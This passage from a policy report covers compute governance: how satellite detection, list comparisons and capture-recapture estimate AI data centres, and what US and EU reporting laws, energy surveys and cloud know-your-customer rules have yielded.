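| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for so small a building |
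| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units on a facility the size of a 12-metre container |

The main evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts is a test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every site above 10 megawatts in the test but missed all four smaller sites, which had 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

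The number of larger sites in the test is not reported, and the result means little without it. If the program found all of ten sites, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it found all of 100, the rate would be at least 97 percent at the same confidence level. The four misses are also weak evidence about small sites, because a program that finds half of them would miss four in a row about one time in sixteen.

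A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms, and their rate matters as much as the rate of misses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. If a program scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have to separate about 10,000 ordinary buildings from at most 1,325 real data centres, then work out which of those ran AI. Electricity records would help only a little, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use large, steady amounts of power.

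A site at the 10-megawatt limit still has substantial computing power. With 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months. Pilz and colleagues found that leading AI supercomputers became 1.34 times as energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold 18,000 H100-equivalents two years from now. Detection by building size therefore becomes less effective even if the satellites and software stay as good as they are.

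All these figures apply only to sites whose owners do not try to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that they did not study concealment in depth and that intelligence agencies may find more than open research can. Satellite surveys are therefore much better evidence about companies that build openly than about a government determined to hide its sites.

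### The TOP500's share of AI compute

A world total makes it possible to estimate what share of AI compute the TOP500 contains. The estimate requires a conversion factor, because the list ranks machines by HPL, a 64-bit test, while H100-equivalents usually refer to 8-bit speed.

The five fastest machines total 7.37 exaflop/s on HPL, and Eagle, in seventh place, adds 0.56. The sixth machine must be between Eagle and JUPITER Booster, which has 1.00. The eighth to tenth machines must each be between Eagle and HANGANG, which is twelfth with 0.34. The top ten therefore total between 9.5 and 10.6 exaflop/s.

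Eagle consists of H100s, so its HPL score gives a convenient rate for converting exaflop/s to H100s. Its 14,400 chips reached 0.561 exaflop/s, or about 25,700 H100s per exaflop/s. The table uses the upper figure for the top ten and compares the results with the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

| Machines and assumption | HPL, exaflop/s | H100-equivalents | Share of 20.2 million |
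|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten, all at Eagle's rate | 10.6 | 272,000 | 1.3% |
| Top ten, with LineShine and Frontier at their 16-bit peaks | 10.6 | 207,000 | 1.0% |
| All 500 machines at Eagle's rate | 19.57 | 502,000 | 2.5% |

Eagle's rate overstates the AI compute of machines built for 64-bit science. It equates LineShine with 56,000 H100s, although LineShine's 16-bit peak equals that of only about 11,000. It equates Frontier with 35,000, although Pilz and colleagues count it as 14,566. The rate probably understates the compute of clusters with the newest AI chips, such as SoftBank's CHIE-4. But even if the true figure for all 500 machines were twice the estimate, it would be only 5 percent of the total.

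The comparison also overstates the TOP500's coverage, because the list dates from November 2026 while the chip count includes only chips sold by the end of 2025. If the world's stock has since grown to 50 million, the list accounts for about 1 percent of it. Colossus 2 alone has more than twice as much AI compute as all 500 listed machines combined.

### Estimating the sites on no list

A total from chip sales shows how much compute a list misses, but not how many sites. Researchers can estimate that number by comparing two independent lists, as they could to find out how many machines the TOP500 omits. Ecologists do the same for the fish in a lake: they mark one catch, put it back and see how many marked fish are in a second. If every fish is equally likely to be in either catch, the total is

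N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number of fish in both and N is the estimated total. The method is known as capture-recapture.

If one list of data centres has 100 sites, another has 80, and 40 sites are on both, the estimated total is 100 × 80 ÷ 40 = 200 sites. The lists together contain 140, so an estimated 60 are on neither.

Data centres are not equally easy to catch, however. Imagine a world with 100 famous sites and 300 obscure ones. Each of two lists includes 80 percent of the famous sites and 10 percent of the obscure ones, so each has 80 + 30 = 110 entries. If the lists are otherwise independent, they should share 64 famous sites and three obscure ones. The formula then gives

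N = 110 × 110 ÷ 67 ≈ 181,

less than half the true number of 400. The famous sites are on both lists because everyone has heard of them. They inflate the overlap and make both lists look more complete than they are.

Researchers can reduce this bias by estimating the two groups separately. For the famous sites, 80 × 80 ÷ 64 gives the correct 100, and for the obscure ones, 30 × 30 ÷ 3 gives the correct 300. But the method is least reliable where the lists are least complete. The estimate for obscure sites depends on just three shared sites, and if there had by chance been two, it would be 450, or with five, 180.

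The survey by Pilz and colleagues offers a real example of the bias. Their dataset contains a possible machine for 12 of the 25 largest training runs. Someone who treated those runs as a second sample would conclude that the dataset covers about half of all AI supercomputers. Judging by chip production, it covers about a tenth. The largest runs come from developers who attract attention, so their machines are easier to find than most.

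Comparing two lists is even more misleading when one was a source for the other. Pilz and colleagues took machines from the TOP500, so nearly every suitable TOP500 machine should be in their dataset. Checking the dataset against the TOP500 would therefore make it appear almost complete.

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) provide a promising second list of AI sites in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. They compiled a list of 9,946 data centres of all kinds from 14,939 web pages and identified 451 candidates for AI use. Only 181 of these had sufficiently specific public evidence of AI at the site. They rightly treat the rest as unresolved, because a lack of public evidence does not show that a site runs no AI. They then use features such as power capacity and liquid cooling to identify further likely AI sites.

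A comparison with the 96 sites that Epoch AI lists would be useful, but it would probably still give too low a total, because both teams rely on company statements, permits and news. However, if one team lists a campus under its developer's name and the other under its tenant's, a careless comparison would miss the overlap and make the total too high. The two teams would also have to agree on dates and on whether to count neighbouring buildings as one site.

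### How much these counts depend on announcements

The web survey depends most heavily on what owners choose to publish. Pilz and colleagues name company announcements, TOP500 entries and the dataset of AI models as their most important sources. They also note that a company may gain from publicising its largest system but has no reason to describe the smaller ones.

Chip accounting is more robust, because Nvidia's revenue and the buyers' total investment would still be public if every buyer stopped talking about its clusters. The breakdown by owner is more fragile. Nvidia sometimes reports the share bought by "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to exclude Meta, and sometimes the share bought by "hyperscalers", which includes it. Epoch AI also relies on analysts' free research, while firms such as SemiAnalysis and Omdia sell more detailed data. If Nvidia stopped describing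 its customers, the world total would remain usable, but the breakdown by owner would become much less certain.

Researchers can use satellite images and permits without the owner's cooperation, but they usually need a hint about where to look. Epoch AI already had Abilene in its earlier dataset of clusters, and another data provider reported the Goodnight site in Texas. While examining Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, the researchers also came across nearby Amazon and Microsoft sites that they had not been looking for. Such finds suggest that searching images systematically could reduce the dependence on news, at least for large buildings. Permits are less dependable outside the United States because rules on publishing them vary widely there.

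The counts also depend on one another. Epoch AI uses its site data to estimate how many chips xAI owns, and its ownership data to guess which chips are at a site. It uses total chip sales to calculate its sites' share of the world's compute. If sales were 20 percent higher than it estimates, coverage would fall from 46 to 38 percent without any change in the list of sites. Agreement between these datasets is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between three teams with separate sources.

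If companies stopped making announcements, analysts could still follow the construction of most very large sites and estimate their power. Identifying the type of chip would be harder, and identifying the customer harder still. Cloud companies often keep secret which AI developer uses a data centre and how much of it, and overhead images don't show this.

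## What mandatory reporting has delivered

Governments can order owners to disclose what satellite images don't show, such as the type of chip in a building. Several have passed or proposed reporting laws since 2023, but only an American executive order required owners to report the AI clusters themselves, and it lasted less than fifteen months. The other laws and surveys collect data on electricity or AI models, from which officials can only infer information about clusters.

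### The American duty to report clusters

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential "large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power to the Commerce Department. These details, along with the owner's name, which comes with the report, are the fields of a compute register.

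The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). A cluster would count if its theoretical maximum for AI training exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second connected its machines. Each quarter, companies would email BIS about any such cluster they were acquiring or planned to acquire within six months, and about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. BIS would then send them questions, which they would have to answer within 30 days.

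The timing was the best part of the proposal. A notice due on 15 April would have had to include everything planned until 15 October, so officials would have learned of many clusters before anyone switched them on. Companies that had reported once would also have had to confirm, for seven quarters, that they had nothing new to report. As with nil reports in the UN arms register, officials could then have told a company with no new cluster from one that had forgotten to report, although the confirmations would not have revealed an owner that had never reported.

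The threshold was less clear than it looked. BIS excluded sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in its data and doubles its advertised speed. It counted a multiplication and the addition that follows as two operations. But it did not specify a precision. Counted this way, an H100 has an advertised peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold is

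10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000.

An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits, so about 50,500 would reach the threshold. The first 100,000 chips of Colossus would have fallen 1 percent short at 16 bits but reached almost twice the threshold at 8 bits. Developers can train models at either precision, so BIS would have had to specify which one counted before some owners could know whether the rule applied to them. Microsoft's Eagle, with 14,400 H100s, would have been well below the threshold either way. The American register would have left out Eagle but included the very large clusters missing from the TOP500.

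The network condition left another gap. With performance counted at 16-bit precision, a company could own ten clusters of 90,000 H100s each and report none of them, as long as the links between the clusters were slow enough.

BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. It did not explain why the range starts at zero, which is odd after a mandatory survey. BIS sent the survey only to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models, so a company that just rented out chips may never have received it. The proposal mentions companies that completed the survey but gives no response rate.

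The proposal also focused more on models than on machines. It listed four topics for BIS to ask about: the development and security of models, the ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the results of safety tests, and other information on safety or national security. The list did not include a cluster's location or capacity, though BIS could have asked about other topics too.

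Under the proposed rule, BIS could have returned an incomplete answer, which the company would have had 14 days to correct. The Defense Production Act, the rule's legal basis, allows the government to inspect records and premises, but the proposal did not provide for routine inspections. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) had already criticised the executive order for lacking practical means of enforcement, such as random spot checks. They warned that companies' own reports may be unreliable because of growing incentives to obscure their results.

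President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS issued a final rule. The American cluster register therefore ended after one confidential survey, and outsiders cannot judge how complete or correct the answers were.

BIS now obtains some information about data centres through export controls instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) wants to stop such companies from renting chips in third countries to get round the limits on chip shipments.

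This rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 has 989 × 16, or about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The result is the same at 8 bits, because the chip is twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the unit avoids the ambiguity of the 2024 proposal. At 16 bits, the threshold is about 130 times lower than the one proposed in 2024. But the rule applies only to data centres with particular customers, so the licence applications will not provide a complete list of large clusters.

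Another provision comes closer to a chip register. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. They are exempt if the recipient belongs to a qualifying company headquartered in the United States, but they must then report the transaction. This will give BIS records of new chips that American companies install in those five countries, but not of chips installed in the United States.

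### Europe's database of data centres

The European Union has a much lower threshold, because its rules are meant to track energy use, not AI. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a European Commission regulation, operators must report every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for about 500 H100s. They send their figures to a European database or a national platform. The categories are energy and sustainability, computing equipment, and data traffic, according to the industry association EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*. Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* mentions yearly electricity and water use among the figures. An official would probably have to infer the number of AI chips at a site from its electricity use.

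Under the directive, the European Commission is to keep the information in the database in aggregated form. Outsiders therefore see only totals and averages, and can't compare an individual site's entry with a satellite image or a building permit.

In the first round, operators had to report on 2023 by 15 September 2024. About 770 sites reported, or 36 percent of the estimated 2,000 or more that were legally required to, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*.

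The authorities are largely to blame. Nine days before the deadline, the Commission told operators in a webinar not to report until their national coordinator had sent them an identification number, but member states had not yet set up procedures for issuing these numbers. Dietrich (2024), in *EED reporting limps out of the gate*, adds that the Commission and most member states were not enforcing the deadline. Germany and the Netherlands were exceptions because they already had national laws with earlier dates. According to the Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations*, the Commission's regulation already applied in Ireland when the government published its guidance for operators, but the government was still writing the directive's duty into national law.

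Many operators also lacked sufficient or accurate data, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. One likely reason is that some operators are landlords, who know how much electricity a tenant's servers use but not necessarily what the servers are. A register of AI clusters would have the same problem wherever one company owns the chips and another runs the site.

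The missing sites also make the totals less reliable. The 87 percent renewable energy figure covers only the sites that reported, and operators with poor figures had more reason not to report. If the other 64 percent of sites used as much electricity each but only 40 percent of it was renewable, the share across all sites would be 57 percent. Reports have been due every 15 May since 2025, so later rounds could be more complete.

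### Laws that apply to AI developers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models rather than computing hardware. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of when a general-purpose model's training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, or of when the developer knows that it will. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

A notification at least gives officials a lower bound on the hardware behind a model. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 290,000 H100-days at 40 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak, for example 3,200 chips running for three months. Officials learn that the developer had at least that much compute for a time, but not necessarily where it was, who owned it or how much more the developer could use. The duty also applies to users of clusters that were far too small for the American rule. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, a tenth of the American threshold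 at 16 bits, can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

Three American states have passed laws covering developers of the largest AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to register. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. New York's register will list companies, and none of the three laws requires an inventory of computing clusters. Auditors in Illinois might see records of computing sites while checking a company's safety measures, but the law does not require them to count chips.

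Heim and colleagues list China, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States among the jurisdictions that were attempting in 2024 to impose reporting requirements on AI firms and compute providers. Such requirements can cover models or customers without producing a list of clusters. Even if Chinese officials have a complete list, it does not help foreign governments unless China shares it. China's public Top 100 ranking conceals the owners of some of the country's fastest machines.

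### Surveys of electricity use

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, has tried to survey both cryptocurrency mines and data centres. Mining machines differ from AI chips, but both need large buildings with a steady power supply, and their owners have similar reasons for secrecy.

On 24 January 2024 EIA asked the White House budget office to approve an emergency survey of miners without the usual public consultation. The office agreed within days. According to *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024), the survey covered 82 companies. They had to send their first answers by 23 February and further ones every month.

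Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry association, sued on 22 February. EIA had justified the emergency survey by citing the rising price of Bitcoin, which encourages mining, and a spell of cold weather that strained the grid. The plaintiffs answered that miners are among the first to reduce their consumption in such weather. On 23 February a judge temporarily barred EIA from requiring answers from Riot or the council's members and ordered it to lock away any data it already had. The two sides settled on 1 March, 37 days after the attempt began. EIA gave up the emergency survey and agreed to destroy the data and to consult the public before any similar collection (Baker McKenzie, *To End a Lawsuit Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey*, 2024).

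Lee Bratcher, the council's president, also objected to the survey's content. In Disruption Banking's *The U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration Agree to Discontinue* (2024), he complained that the government was demanding sensitive business information under threat of criminal penalties and promising to publish it. The Sierra Club (2024), an environmental group, had defended the survey as a way to give grid operators data they lacked, and argued that mining had already raised prices and made the Texas grid less reliable. The settlement did not decide between these arguments and left EIA free to ask the same questions after a normal consultation. The case is therefore evidence that a rushed procedure can stop a survey, but it does not show that companies have a right to keep their electricity use secret.

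EIA has moved more cautiously with data centres. In March 2026 it started three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area of Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) wanted to learn which questions would produce good data, and asked each of the 196 companies it identified there to report on at least one site. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) criticised the pilots for being voluntary and covering only a fraction of the country's data centres. EIA's head, Tristan Abbey, had told her in a letter that the pilots' legal basis did not allow compulsory questions and that he planned a mandatory national survey once they were finished.

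On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed a yearly survey of all American data centres designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. It expects 1,400 respondents and plans to begin in 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The public can comment until 26 January 2027. The notice does not state whether companies will have to answer. Each survey would cover the previous year, so a site that opens in January 2027 would not appear until the 2028 survey. At the recent rate of growth, the size of the largest AI data centre would have more than tripled by then.

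For now, even the national total is an estimate. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) calculates it from equipment shipments, models of each device's power use, and simulations of cooling systems.

Electricity companies may prove better sources of information than data centre owners. *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a law on 3 December 2026 that deals mainly with permits and the costs of the power grid. The law will also require utilities to report the electricity they sell to data centres separately, according to a senator's summary cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). These figures will probably be totals for each utility, but where a small utility serves only one data centre, the total would reveal that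 site's consumption.

Federal regulators have also approved a requirement for utilities, including those in PJM's territory, which covers much of the eastern United States, to report customers with loads of 50 megawatts or more to a register. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) adds that the body responsible for grid reliability has proposed technical standards for computing sites of the same size. With hardware like that at OpenAI's site in Abilene, 50 megawatts would power up to about 60,000 H100-equivalents, slightly above the threshold in the revoked duty to report clusters, measured at 8-bit precision. The register could capture many of the sites that the order was meant to cover, and it does not depend on owners' willingness to report. But it records power rather than chips, and a site that generates its own electricity could look smaller than it is or not appear at all.

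| Regime | Who reports, and above what size | What officials learn about hardware | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster duty | owners of clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second | existence, location, computing power | revoked in January 2025 |
| EU data-centre database | operators of sites of 500 kW or more | energy, equipment, data traffic | in force; 36% response in first round |
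| EU AI Act | developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | a lower bound on the compute used | in force |
| State AI laws | developers of the largest models | almost nothing | California in force; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| EIA mining survey | 82 mining companies | electricity use | stopped in 2024, data destroyed |
| EIA data-centre survey | sites of 1 MW or more | energy use and physical features | proposed for 2027 |
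| Large-load register | utilities, for customers of 50 MW or more | power demand | approved |

### Trade secrets, security and burden

Companies object most strongly to publication. A rival who knows how many chips a developer has, and when more will arrive, can guess when that developer's next model will be ready. Officials have mostly chosen to meet this objection by keeping the reports confidential. BIS would have withheld all the information it received unless the President decided that secrecy harmed national defence. EIA plans to publish only totals from its data-centre survey, and the statistics law it relies on generally forbids using a company's answers for anything except statistics. EIA might therefore learn of a suspicious site and be unable to tell the export control officers at BIS.

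Confidentiality also rules out the kind of outside check that Jones used to find duplicates in the TOP500. Officials could still publish how many owners should have reported, how many did, and how many errors inspectors found, without revealing anything about individual sites. The European response rate is embarrassing, but publishing it lets outsiders judge the database. BIS published nothing comparable about its survey.

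A complete list of clusters would also interest spies and saboteurs. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The additional risk is small for the largest sites, because Epoch AI already publishes their locations and estimates of their capacity. It is greater for smaller sites and for the other information BIS wanted, such as how companies protect their model weights. BIS could have reduced the damage from a leak by storing locations and capacities separately from descriptions of companies' defences.

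The burden on companies is a weaker objection, at least for large ones. Voltgrid News calculates that EIA expects its survey to take 8.7 hours per response, which costs about $830 at the agency's hourly rate. BIS expected companies to spend 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared this equally, each would spend 333 hours, or about $32,000 at the same rate. By comparison, the hardware of the first Colossus cost $7 billion. Small operators have a stronger objection because they may have to install meters or question their tenants before they can answer.

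### Thresholds that age, and exemptions

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As clusters grow, it applies to more owners. In March 2025 the first Colossus had about twice the American threshold, measured at 16-bit precision. The smallest site in Epoch AI's current top five has about fifteen times the threshold, measured at 8-bit precision. Better algorithms also make clusters below the threshold more important. Raising the threshold reduces the reporting burden but exempts more of these clusters.

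Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise such limits, using broad tests of models' abilities to see how far the compute needed for them had fallen. They point out that the European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without a full vote in Parliament. BIS could also have updated its technical conditions. This authority is useful, but using it often makes it harder to compare one year's register with the next.

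Thresholds in megawatts also become outdated. If AI hardware continues to become 1.34 times as efficient each year, a megawatt will provide 4.3 times as much compute in five years. A site just below EIA's limit could then have about 5,200 H100-equivalents, instead of today's 1,200, without having to report.

Exemptions for national security create a gap that no reporting threshold can close. The EU's directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. BIS would have required reports from individuals, companies and other organisations, but its definition did not mention government agencies, so it might have left out the National Security Agency's machines. Governments can reasonably argue that adversaries should not learn the size of their military computers. They could still publish one total for all exempt systems, or list them without naming the agency, as the TOP500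 did in 1998. Readers would then know how large the gap was. Under an international agreement, however, other states may most want to see the military machines.

### How much compulsion adds

In the EU's first reporting round, 36 percent of the data centres legally required to report did so, which shows that a law is not enough to make a register complete. Participation was about the same in the voluntary UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which a third of UN members reported in 2024, though the two groups are very different and the similarity may be a coincidence. Reporting under the American law on clinical trial results also had large gaps.

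The European result is weak evidence about reporting laws that governments enforce. Some operators did not report because the Commission had told them to wait, and in most countries those who ignored the deadline faced no penalty. The result also measures the share of sites that reported, not the share of compute. If the largest operators reported and the small ones did not, the database could contain most of Europe's capacity.

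How large a penalty would have to be depends on the chance of detection. In the earlier example of a hundred owners, those with a capacity above 80 lost 60 by disclosing it, while outsiders credited silent owners with 43. An owner just above 80 would have 20 left after disclosure, so silence is worth about 23 more to it. The owner will register only if

fine × chance of detection > 23.

If officials detect half of all owners who don't report, a fine of 46 is enough. If they detect one in ten, the fine has to be 230, more than twice the capacity of the largest owner. A regulator can therefore rely on moderate fines for sites that show up clearly in satellite images, but would need much larger ones for sites that look like ordinary warehouses.

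Officials also have to know whom to ask. BIS sent its survey to companies it had already identified, and EIA first had to find the 196 companies in its pilot regions. A general legal duty also applies to owners who never receive a letter, but officials can pursue them only after learning about them from another source, for example by comparing the register with utilities' records, chip sales and building permits. Voluntary registers would benefit from the same comparison, but their organisers could only invite a missing owner to take part, while a regulator could demand an answer and impose a fine.

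National laws also leave gaps between countries. BIS's rule would have applied to American companies and their foreign branches, while the EU's database covers sites on European territory, whoever owns them. Even if both had worked perfectly, they would have missed an Emirati company's cluster in Abu Dhabi, while a large cluster run by an American company's Irish branch would have appeared on both lists.

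## What cloud providers can report about their customers

Even a complete list of clusters would not show who uses them. Many AI developers rent their compute, so the owner of the chips, the operator of the building and the user can be three different companies in three countries. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, sells computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A register could correctly list those data centres and name Megaspeed as the owner of the chips without identifying the Chinese users.

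Cloud providers know more about who rents their chips because they bill their customers. Several governments have considered requiring them to identify their customers and keep or report records of them. These requirements are called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, after the rules for banks.

### One customer and three providers

Suppose that a law requires providers to report every customer that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. A developer rents 26,000 H100s from each of three providers for 90 days. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, the work done at each provider is

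26,000 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Each of the three providers is 20 percent below the legal reporting threshold, so each reports nothing. Together, they have supplied 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the threshold.

Distance can slow a run split in this way, but other work is easy to split. For example, when a developer runs thousands of copies of a finished model to produce training data for the next one, the copies need almost no connection to each other.

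Lowering the reporting threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would force the developer to split its 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP among 25 providers instead of three to avoid being reported, but the providers would also have to report many more ordinary customers. Alternatively, an authority could collect reports on every customer above 10²⁵ FLOP and add up each customer's use across providers. It would then see the developer's full total, unless the developer had rented through three subsidiaries with unrelated names. The providers would have to find out who owns each customer to catch that.

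Bank regulators have long dealt with the same tactic, which they call structuring. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers deposit $9,000 at a time. Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report. A compute law could include a similar ban, though it would mainly deter companies with assets or business to lose in the country that passed it.

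### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues want compute providers to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would protect models from theft and also serve as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. As record keepers, they would store data on how much compute each customer used. They would often share it only in response to a legal demand such as a warrant, although regulators could require automatic reports of very large training runs. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and compare customers' activity with what those customers had told the regulator. As enforcers, they would refuse or cut off customers that broke the rules, such as a developer without a required licence.

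Providers already collect much of the necessary data for billing and for managing their machines.

| Signal | What a provider can infer | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | who is responsible for the account | a reseller or shell company in between |
| Chip-hours | the most compute the customer can have used | idle or poorly used chips |
| Network traffic | whether many chips are working on one task | scientific programs with similar traffic |
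| Power draw | whether the load is steady, as in long training runs, or follows users' daily habits | mixed jobs, or dummy work added as a disguise |

Heim and colleagues think such data would probably let providers distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and estimate how much compute a large job used. They also list disguised workloads as an unsolved problem.

In the three-provider case, whether the providers must report depends on which signal the law uses. Each provider can calculate from its invoice that 26,000 H100s could have performed at most 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 16-bit precision. If the law applied its reporting threshold to this maximum, all three would have to report, and the developer would need at least six providers to stay below the threshold. An auditor could check compliance from invoices alone. But providers would also have to report customers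 whose chips had been idle half the time.

Without access to a customer's code and data, a provider can't verify what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. It can detect a large training run without knowing whether the resulting model will design proteins or write malware. Heim and colleagues hope that special hardware will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing their work.

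### The American proposal of January 2024

The United States came closest to a general duty of this kind, initially in response to hacking. Foreign attackers had been renting American servers and switching to new ones before investigators could identify them. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers (Executive Order 13984). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added reports on AI training in 2023. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the two in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented machines on which customers run their own software.

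American providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and certify their procedures to BIS every year. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, they would also have been responsible for foreign resellers, which rent American capacity and rent it out again. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* explains that a provider would have had to end its relationship within 30 days with any reseller that failed to correct problems the provider had identified. The reseller rules mattered because a reseller that doesn't check identities can hide any number of users behind one respectable account.

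Providers would also have had to report transactions with foreign customers that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Each report would have included at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The duty would have applied when a provider had "knowledge", which included awareness of a high probability, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. A provider therefore could not have avoided the duty by deliberately staying ignorant. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that BIS left the technical definition of a large model for the Commerce Secretary to decide later. As a result, nobody could estimate how many runs providers would report.

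The proposal had two large gaps. It did not cover American customers, whom Heim and colleagues wanted to include if they used enough compute to train frontier models. It also left out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, so a customer might have avoided the checks by signing with one of them. A provider could also apply to exempt itself, a type of account or a reseller from the identity checks if it showed that it followed good security practices against abuse.

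BIS had received 21 comments on the identity checks in a 2021 consultation, before anyone had proposed the training reports. Many commenters supported keeping records on customers. Most who discussed cost expected it to be substantial, and some asked for checks that varied with the risk. Others doubted that the checks would work, since experienced hackers know how to evade them. Some warned that foreign customers would switch to foreign providers. Many hoped that providers with good security practices would be exempt and so avoid the cost of compliance, while others thought that any exemption would defeat the purpose of the checks.

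The comments also give reason to doubt that providers already know who their customers are. Commenters reported that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account and normally asked only for an email address and a means of payment. That may be enough for someone who rents one server for an afternoon, but a customer that wants 26,000 chips for three months will usually have to negotiate a contract, so the provider should know much more about it. The doubts about evasion are also weaker at this scale, because a developer can't easily abandon a large training run and open another account, as a hacker can do within minutes with one rented server.

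BIS apparently never finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still described it as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the order behind the training reports. The order behind the identity checks remains in force, and a later presidential notice in the Federal Register describes the threat from foreign hackers as continuing. The Commerce Department could therefore still require providers to identify foreign customers, but it would need another legal basis to require reports on AI training.

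### Renting chips that export controls forbid buying

Congress and BIS have since shifted their focus from hackers to Chinese AI developers. BIS concluded in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent advanced chips that they could not legally buy.

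The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. In *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Senate to prioritise the bill, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly, which could leave some rented compute outside BIS's reach.

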